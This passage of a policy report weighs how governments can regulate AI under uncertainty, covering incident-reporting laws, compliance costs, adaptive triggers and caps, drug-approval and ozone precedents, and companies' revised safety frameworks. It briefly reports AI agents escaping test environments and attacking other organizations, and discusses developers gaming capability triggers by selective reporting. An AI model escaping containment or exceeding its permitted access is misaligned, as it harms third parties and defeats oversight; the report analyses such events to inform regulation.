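| Incident reports | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California adopted its AI auditing laws in September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026) described them as a way to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the laws don't require companies to hire an auditor, and that New York and Illinois have laws similar to California's SB 53. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety audits, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing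 AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The 2025 comparison by Casper and colleagues also needs a correction. It listed Brazil's AI bill as enacted and credited the country with risk assessments, shutdown procedures and incident reports, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* still described the bill as a proposal in May 2026.

SB 53 will probably produce less evidence than the table suggests. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the incidents that developers must report. Most involve death, injury or the realization of a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer also counts, but only if the deception increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may therefore not count. Estimating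 how often agents misbehave requires records of many small incidents, but the law mostly collects reports of rare, large ones. The reports are also confidential, and the public sees only an anonymized annual summary.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to tell how the new transparency laws in California, the European Union and South Korea would affect risks.

### What process rules cost

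The claim that process rules are cheap holds up well when they apply to a few large developers. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examined a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports from such developers. The government estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage a Californian study used for lawyers, this is about $34,000 per company. Trade groups said the government's estimate was far too low. But even the highest figure Rinehart quotes, $815,500 a year, is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company subject to SB 53's extra duties.

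Costs rise quickly as a rule covers more companies. California's privacy rules require risk assessments that would take a business about 120 hours and cost it $6,768 in the first year. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, the total would be $354 million, about 700 times the official estimate for the federal rule. Rinehart puts the ten-year cost in that case at $8 billion to $12 billion, but the annual costs in the same article add up to only about a tenth of that. Official estimates are unreliable too. Rinehart cites a government review that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

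Broader laws usually have higher cost estimates. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's cost, and as much as €400,000 for some types of system. That amount would be negligible for a frontier developer but a fifth of the budget for a start-up's €2 million product. According to AEI, an American think tank, California officials thought that AB 1018, a bill with audits and a right to appeal automated decisions, might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

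Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued that this is especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate is therefore little help in judging what it would cost to make a dozen developers report incidents. A national reporting standard would address much of Schruers's complaint.

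### From reporting to restriction

Opponents also worry that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues concede that this can happen, but reply that officials would be acting because new information had persuaded them, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

California's recent history partly supports the worry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which required transparency but not audits or a shutdown mechanism. Little more than a year later, he released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

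But the reports under SB 53 were probably not the main cause. Newsom ordered the review after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organizations, and SB 53 may not have required companies to report some of those attacks. SB 1047, which preceded SB 53, had already included audits and a shutdown mechanism. Political pressure had also worked against audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to satisfy SB 53's opponents.

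Casper and colleagues' reply depends on officials interpreting the information sensibly, which is easier if companies also have to report how much work their agents do.

### Paperwork in place of safety

A more serious danger is that developers will produce documents without improving safety. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published safety plan, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a commitment to a specific response at a precise danger level, so the law may reward vague plans. Transformer reports that Amodei favours transparency laws partly because overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater", but transparency laws can have the same problem.

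Developers may also decide that breaking the law is cheaper than complying. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws on disclosing training data, under which honest disclosure may expose a company to copyright or privacy claims. The Californian law it discusses sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. If disclosure carried a 1 per cent chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit, it would cost the developer $1 million on average. The European Union's maximum fine for breaking its transparency rules, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, could make disclosure the cheaper choice.

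Independent audits would help, but auditors rely on the companies they audit for business. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told a legislative hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs. California's expert panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should license auditors and be able to revoke licences. It also recommended making developers report more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours.

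These remedies make process rules more expensive, but the rules are probably still cheap for a frontier developer. It is better to judge such a rule by whether an outsider could use the reports to discover that a developer's safeguards had failed.

### Defences that help whether or not AI is very dangerous

Some measures are worthwhile even if it never becomes clear how dangerous AI is. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on securing the software of hospitals and power companies. This prevents $12 billion of damage from ordinary cyberattacks, and another $50 billion if AI makes attacks much worse. The net gain is $2 billion in one case and $52 billion in the other, so the programme is better than doing nothing under expected value, maximin and minimax regret. If it prevented only $8 billion of ordinary damage, it would lose $2 billion unless AI made attacks much worse, and the government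 would again have to judge how likely that was.

Such defences also work whichever AI system an attacker uses. Once a hospital has repaired a flaw in its software, no chatbot can help an attacker exploit it. The *Science* article similarly argues that suppliers of dangerous materials can be a better target for policy on biological weapons than the AI system.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They doubt that aligning models or limiting access to them will be enough, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for resilience and made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They warned that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

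This approach is slow to put in place. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organizations change more slowly than AI capabilities do, and this applies to hospitals repairing their software as much as to companies adopting AI. Resilience also offers much less protection against a system that can outwit its defenders.

### Which risks to address now

Google DeepMind has a rule for deciding which risks can wait. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, recommend handling most risks by "observe and mitigate": release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then add stricter safeguards where they are needed. They cite airline deregulation, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe, as a warning against premature rules. (The example is weaker than it looks, because deregulation removed controls on fares and routes,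 not safety rules.)

This approach doesn't work for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting to observe them first is too dangerous. For these harms, the rule is that researchers should start work on defences now if they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise. Otherwise they should defer that work, because later evidence may show that the worry was unfounded or make a defence easier to design. On this basis, Shah and colleagues address misuse and AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions, but defer the novel risks of superintelligence and of systems that edit their own weights.

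The rule depends on AI capabilities growing without large jumps as computing and research effort increase. Such growth can still be very fast. Suppose researchers can foresee a danger four doublings of research effort before it arrives, and need a year to build a defence. If effort doubles every six months, they have two years. If AI speeds up research so that effort doubles every two months, they have only eight months. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to accelerate safety research too, but they admit it is hard to predict whether safety would keep up in the longer term.

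Deferred risks also need regular review. In 2025, Shah and colleagues deferred the risk that a system's goals might change as it learned new concepts during a task, partly because models were poor at that kind of learning. They cited ARC-AGI, a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Models have since become far better at such tests, so this decision is due for review.

A government could use the same rule, but it can't foresee much if developers keep their strongest models private. Registration and reports on internal use would make it safer to defer action on a risk.

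### Four instruments compared

The final table ranks four possible first policies. In it, the testing duty requires developers to publish results but doesn't block releases, and the hard limit is a national cap on how capable systems may become. The ranks are judgments based on the evidence so far, and 1 is always best.

A hard limit can do the most harm if it is a mistake, because it can block valuable uses or even increase the danger. Limits can also affect more people than intended. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and that within hours the company had switched them off for every customer. But a national limit may be easier to repeal than a tax credit, because powerful companies would lobby against the limit and for the credit.

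The table leaves out how much harm each policy prevents when it works, and including that could almost reverse the order. Disclosure stops few disasters directly, while a limit might prevent the worst one. Moving from disclosure to a limit also takes time. More than two years after the veto of SB 1047, California still doesn't require an independent audit. A government that thinks a catastrophe is possible within a few years should therefore start with disclosure and testing, but prepare a limit at the same time.

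| Policy | Evidence needed | Evidence produced | Ease of reversal | Cost if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | 1: developers have useful records | 1: shows what happens in real use | 1: little depends on it | 1: some wasted staff time |
| Testing duty | 2: the tests measure a relevant danger | 2: shows what systems can do, but not how people use them | 2: auditors may defend it | 2: testing costs and false reassurance |
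| Tax credit | 3: the credit pays for new and useful research | 3: published research, but its extra effect is hard to detect | 4: recipients will defend it | 3: public money spent on relabelled or planned work |
| Hard limit | 4: the danger is large and the limit reduces it | 4: little about the systems it prevents | 3: companies will oppose it, but lost time is gone | 4: lost benefits, a lost lead or greater danger |

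## Writing revision into the policy

A government that chooses its first policy on weak evidence should expect to get some of it wrong. It can prepare for that with an *adaptive mechanism*, a provision that changes the policy's strength or scope as evidence arrives. The main kinds differ in who has to notice the evidence and what happens if nobody does.

| Mechanism | Who observes what | What changes | How it can fail |
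|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | An agency studies the policy's effects by a fixed date | Whatever officials then decide | The review comes late, or nobody acts on it |
| Sunset clause | Legislators look at the results before an expiry date | The policy lapses unless they renew it | They renew it without looking, or let a useful policy die |
| Trigger | A tester or regulator watches for an observation fixed in advance, such as a test score or an accident | A stated response comes into force | The test misses the danger, or a developer chooses which result to report |
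| Delegated power | An agency's experts follow the technology | The agency moves a threshold without a new law | Industry wins over the agency, or the agency never uses the power |
| Formula | A statistician records a published number | The rate or limit moves automatically | The formula goes out of date, or firms manipulate the number |

A policy with a scheduled review continues even if officials miss the review, but a policy with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause therefore makes the policy's supporters responsible for producing evidence that it works. That suits a subsidy, whose recipients have the money and the motive to produce it. It suits a safety rule less well, because the rule works by preventing accidents, and it is hard to show that an accident would have happened without it.

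### Triggers

Triggers are fast because the argument about what to do has already taken place, but they are sensitive to noise. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds at half or more of 100 dangerous tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55 per cent will score below half about 13 per cent of the time. If its developer can try five fresh sets of 100 tasks and report the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the safeguards rises to 51 per cent. A regulator can prevent this selective reporting by choosing the tasks and counting every attempt.

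A trigger is also useless if the test comes too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that OpenAI rushed its evaluations of GPT-4o in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standard for harmful persuasion.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments watch for AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and for AI automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the RAND report under the direction of human researchers. On METR's trend, the first development is close. The time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in under six months, though only at a 50 per cent success rate.

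But Sarma and colleagues want such events to prompt a reassessment and advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy has barely changed. When a system reaches a threshold, people dispute what that means. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. Many later models clustered in the high 80s. A trigger set at the human experts' level of around 90 per cent would have depended on differences of a few points that may have meant very little.

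A trigger that only starts a discussion brings back the delay. A reasonable compromise is to make cheap responses automatic, such as an outside test within 30 days, and let officials decide on expensive ones.

### Thresholds that someone or something else can move

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission can change that number without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. Under California's SB 53, a state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European process is faster, but it also makes the rule easier to weaken.

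A formula could adjust the threshold without anyone having to decide on each change. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations has to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering equally capable models. The law could include that schedule. But if the true halving time is a year, the right threshold after two years is 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the formula will cover models trained with as little as half the computing legislators intended. It will also cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

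### Why a cap should follow the regulator's own evidence

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) work out which kind of limit is safest when a developer knows more than its regulator. They model one developer of a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The developer can privately learn which during development, but it cannot undo what it has developed. For any given level of confidence that the technology is beneficial, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable kind of learning.

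An invented example shows why a regulator can trust a developer's decision to stop more than its decision to continue. Suppose society gains 10 from each step of development if the technology is safe and loses 40 if it is harmful. The developer gains 10 or loses only 10, because other people bear most of the harm. If we ignore what either would learn from the next step, the developer goes on as long as it is more than 50 per cent sure that the technology is safe, while society would want it to be more than 80 per cent sure. If the developer decides to stop, its confidence has fallen below 50 per cent, so society would want it to stop too. If it decides to go on, its confidence could be 95 per cent or 55 per cent, and the regulator can't tell which.

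The best policy in the model uses this difference. The developer pays a fixed fee and no further charges as development proceeds, so the fee does not distort its decision about when to stop. It must stop at a hard cap, whatever it believes by then. Koh and Sanguanmoo set the cap at the level that maximizes the combined expected gain of the developer and regulator, and set the fee equal to what the developer expects to gain by reaching the cap. They compare this policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms can try out products under lighter rules within fixed limits.

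The cap protects against long periods without bad news. Suppose the developer starts out 50 per cent sure that a technology is safe, and a harmful technology has a 20 per cent chance of being exposed at each step. After three steps without bad news, the developer is 66 per cent sure. That is enough for the developer to continue but not enough for society to want it to, and a harmful technology would get through three steps unexposed about half the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a cap, the regulator's losses in cases like this can grow without limit. A steady tax on development does not solve the problem, because in the worst case the developer's optimism grows fast enough to make the tax worth paying.

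If the regulator also learns, the best cap changes over time. It rises as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and falls as the regulator becomes more worried. Nothing else should change it, so the regulator should not raise it merely because a developer is eager to continue. A regulator without its own experts or data would never have grounds to change the cap, so an adaptive cap depends on the evidence-gathering rules in the previous section.

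### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the passage of time. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the product. In this model, the best policy is to cap how much the technology can scale in each period and update the cap as evidence arrives. The developer pays nothing below the cap. The regulator sets each period's cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

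They prove that no other policy offers a better guarantee, whatever the developer learns and however much of the harm it ignores. A developer that goes slower than the limit is keeping the option to hold back if bad news arrives. Society has more to lose than the developer from a harmful technology, so it gains at least as much from that restraint.

A regulator might announce a tax schedule that looks best today and later want to change it. A developer that expects this can adjust its behaviour to influence the new schedule. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one among the policies with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. The policy therefore does not depend on the regulator keeping a promise, which is useful in a democracy, where legislators cannot bind their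 successors. Gan's fixed ceiling, by contrast, requires the regulator to commit years in advance.

This is less extreme than Tokson's use of maximin. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the worst only about what the developer might know or want. The regulator still assigns ordinary probabilities to the danger itself, so an unlikely catastrophe does not determine the regulator's choice on its own.

The models leave out a great deal. They include only one developer, so they can't be used to answer the objection that a rival will overtake whoever slows down. In the models, the regulator also interprets its evidence correctly and can see how far the technology has scaled, and nobody lobbies. Koh and Sanguanmoo do add safety research in an extension, where a harmful technology can become safe over time, though less easily at large scale. The speed limit is still the best policy in that case.

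They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, they also thought society was perhaps "still some distance from warranting any policy action", because more powerful AI had not yet caused significant harm. Amodei's proposed speed limit, which an agency could tighten, is the closest current proposal to an adaptive one.

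### How often governments revise their rules

The theory assumes that the regulator will update the policy, but American experience gives little reason to assume this. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for federal programmes that had both committed in advance to reconsider a rule and organized research to inform the decision. They found five among the 32 initiatives they examined. The five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

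Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of those reviews had happened. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. Others, including NHTSA, the highway safety agency, published studies of their rules but didn't use them to make changes. The NHTSA staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used one of its studies to adjust a rule. It did rewrite its air bag test, but only after children had died. The survey was preliminary and the search informal, so there may be more than five good examples.

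The air pollution programme is the most developed. Since 1980 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its health standards every five years. Agency scientists summarize the research, an outside committee checks the summary, and officials then decide whether to change the standard. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits, but the reviews still changed what the government regulated. The standard for airborne particles first covered all suspended particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest ones did the most harm. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The stakes justified it, since estimates McCray and colleagues cite imply that particle rules account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all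 American regulation.

AI policy may need the same kind of change. If training computation is as crude a measure as total suspended particles were, a review that can only raise or lower the threshold will not help.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities have carried out over 80 per cent of them.

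McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted substantive self-correction. Reviews cost money, and changing a rule can look like admitting failure. Companies may also prefer a bad but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Legislators therefore have to include the review, and a budget for the research, in the original law.

### Drugs approved before the proof

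Accelerated drug approval is probably the closest large precedent for acting first and learning afterwards. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

Many of those trials came late or not at all. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of the 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed their deadline. By August 2025, manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn 31 cancer uses. For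 the 23 approved on the basis of trials without a comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average and more than ten in the slowest case.

Early approval also lengthened some patients' lives. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs approved early between 2012 and 2020, and that they gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals account for 68 per cent of that gain. Only 45 per cent of the patients received a drug that lengthened survival for their condition, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

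The weakness was that when no evidence arrived, the drug stayed on sale and its manufacturer kept earning money from it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 uses that eventually won regular approval, and the most beneficial drugs tended to win it soonest. A regulator can therefore treat a delay as a sign that a drug may not work. Suppose 60 per cent of drugs work, and manufacturers finish the trial on time for 80 per cent of those that work but only 40 per cent of those that don't. If a trial is late, the chance that the drug works falls from 60 to 33 per cent.

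In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The equivalent for AI would be to start collecting data before the government pays the first tax credit or the first model passes a test.

### The Montreal Protocol

McCray and colleagues also mention international agreements that provide for planned adaptation, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996.

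Under the treaty, panels of experts report on the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. If members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify for itself. The members could therefore start with a limit that was too weak and correct it within a few years.

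AI lacks several things that helped governments regulate CFCs. Governments could count the chemicals in tonnes, scientists could measure the ozone layer without asking the producers, and substitutes soon became available. There is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous capability in AI, and the companies hold much of the evidence. A few companies made most CFCs, and AI development is similarly concentrated so far.

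### What AI companies did with their own triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in 2024. Each company named dangerous capabilities and promised stronger safeguards, or a halt, if a model reached them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) points out that each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can revise its framework whenever it likes.

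Early revisions were mostly refinements. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automating AI research into two, one for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher and one for models that can dramatically speed up progress. It also added a threshold for models that can help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

Then test results became unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Treating an unclear result as a positive one was cautious, and it caused little disruption because the safeguards mainly affected a narrow set of requests. The same rule is much more disruptive when the stated response is to stop development.

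In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company will no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* adds that Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to determine when a model crosses a threshold. The company also introduced published risk reports, outside reviewers for them and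 a roadmap of safety goals.

The person who led the policy's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi would rather Anthropic retreat openly than silently, but objects that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

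OpenAI's framework also has a clause that lets the company loosen its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first, according to The AI Downside. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

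These revisions could reflect honest learning, since some of the original thresholds were vague and one company pausing alone might have achieved little. The company could also have loosened its commitments because they became expensive to keep, as any company might. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the same company observes the evidence, decides on the change and profits from a looser rule. A law that bound every domestic developer would at least remove domestic competition as an excuse for loosening commitments.

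One of Anthropic's additions is worth copying. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or changed. One goal, from February 2026, was to build by January 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outside hackers it pays. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October. The company judged the result itself, but readers can at least check it against the original goal. A regulator could require such an archive and let developers tighten their thresholds at once but loosen them only after 90 days' public notice.

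### A revision schedule for the tax credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on a ten-year sunset clause to prompt a review of its proposed credit. The schedule below would revise the credit sooner. Its numbers are illustrative, and the cost of new research means the public cost of each new dollar of research, as in the earlier estimates.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Starting rate | 25 per cent of safety spending above a baseline |
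| Baseline | Safety's share of the developer's research budget in the three years before the law, applied to this year's budget |
| Coverage | Four of the eight research areas, drawn by lot, in years 1 and 2; all eight from year 3 |
| Data, every year | Spending, staff hours and computing in all eight areas; total research spending; results of tests that outsiders design and run |
| Review | An independent body reports after 30 months, and the new rate applies from year 4 |
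| Raise to 35 per cent | New research costs less than $0.75, and outside testers find fewer failures |
| Lower to 15 per cent | New research costs $1.50 to $2.50 |
| End | New research costs more than $2.50, or auditors find that developers relabelled over a quarter of their claims |
| Keep at 25 per cent | Any other clear result |
| No clear result | The rate falls by 5 percentage points a year from year 4 |
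| Expiry | End of year 6, unless Congress renews the credit after a second review |

The baseline is the share of its research budget that a developer used to spend on safety, multiplied by its current research budget. If a developer used to spend 5 per cent and now has a budget of $2 billion, its baseline is $100 million. If it spends $140 million on safety, it earns 25 per cent of the extra $40 million, or $10 million. Spending more this year does not raise the required share next year, so developers have much less reason to alternate between high and low safety budgets. They still have a reason to understate their total research spending, but auditors can compare the reported figure with their ordinary tax returns.

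The lottery provides a comparison group, which is otherwise hard to find with so few developers. With five developers, the credit covers 20 pairs of developer and area and leaves 20 uncovered. If two-year spending growth has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 25 points either way. If spending in the covered areas started at $400 million and grew by 30 points more than in the others, the best estimate of new research is $120 million, but anything from $20 million to $220 million is plausible. If the credit cost $100 million, each dollar of new research cost between $0.45 and $5. Some values in that range meet the condition for raising the rate, and others meet the condition for ending the credit.

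Developers could also distort the comparison by moving work between areas. If they shift $30 million from uncovered areas to covered ones, the covered areas gain $30 million and the others lose $30 million, so the comparison would show $60 million of new research when there was none. The review therefore also has to check total safety spending.

An unclear result is thus quite likely, so the rule for that case is the most important one in the table. Letting the rate fall when the result is unclear gives companies that want the credit a reason to supply better data, a reason that drug manufacturers lacked while their products stayed on sale. But the credit's opponents in Congress could cut the reviewing body's funding and wait for the rate to fall. To limit this risk, the law could fund the review in advance and let outsiders sue if it is late, as they did over air pollution. A developer that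 withholds its data should lose that year's credit.

Thirty months is also a long time at the current pace of AI. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon will reach 160 hours, about a working month, in roughly nine months. The law could require an early decision on which research qualifies once the horizon reaches that length, but leave the rate unchanged until there are two years of spending data.

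The rule on missing evidence should be different for other policies. A duty to report incidents should stay even if nobody can tell whether it is working, because it is a small burden and ending it would remove the records needed to find out. A cap on dangerous development should not lapse just because a review is late, since the developers who want it gone hold much of the evidence. It should stay in force while a court or the legislature compels the review, but only for a limited period. Otherwise a regulator could keep a useless and very burdensome cap by never studying it.

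## Judging a proposed delay by the record of earlier ones

People who ask a government to put off a safety policy usually say that it will know more later. A legislator can test that claim with five questions:

- What evidence or tool is the government waiting for?
- Who has to produce it?
- By what date?
- What protects people in the meantime?
- When governments waited for something similar before, did it arrive?

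If nobody has to produce the evidence by a set date, the chance that research settles the question in time (*q* in the two-period example) is probably low.

### The European Union's late standards

The EU's AI Act puts detailed requirements on *high-risk* systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The law leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards* and presumes that companies following them comply. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself how to prove that a hiring system is robust enough, and a regulator may disagree.

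The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to deliver these documents by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one. In a presentation to national officials, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), they said this was because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, people from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

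The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed that they instead start a set period after the Commission decided that standards or other tools, such as its own guidelines, were available. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives that period as six months for listed uses such as hiring and twelve months for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. If the Commission never confirmed that the tools were ready, the rules would have started anyway, in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

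The final law keeps those two dates but drops the condition. Both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the conditional start, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Parliament's committees wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Telecommunications companies wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place, while the European branch of the trade group CCIA asked for the two fixed dates that legislators chose.

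Fixing the dates probably reduced protection only slightly. Without fixed dates, the hiring rules could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had declared the tools ready before June 2027, and companies would have had a strong incentive to argue that the tools weren't ready. But neither version penalizes anyone if the standards are late again. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asks the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time", but only in its preamble, which is not binding.

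The postponement may also continue to have effects after it officially ends. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Most software changes too often for that, but the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid large changes, including ones that would make a system safer.

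The Commission estimated that the later start would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. An assessment could have compared the saving with the harm that the rules might have prevented in the extra 16 months. The Commission therefore postponed the rules without measuring their benefit, which people who propose safety rules are often told to do first.

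Late standards may not have been the only reason for the postponement. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports that technology companies had lobbied to soften the law and that the United States had put pressure on the EU. Temporary guidance was one alternative to postponement. In April 2025 a Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might offer it to companies if the standards were late. The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

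CEN and CENELEC published one of the standards, EN 18286, in July 2026, more than three years after the Commission's request, and it took legal effect in October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, which means how a company controls and documents its development work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The others, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development in October. A year earlier, the standards bodies had announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that exceptional measures would make key standards available by the end of 2026.

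The EU treated general-purpose models differently.

| Rules | Planned start | Start now | How a company can show that it complies |
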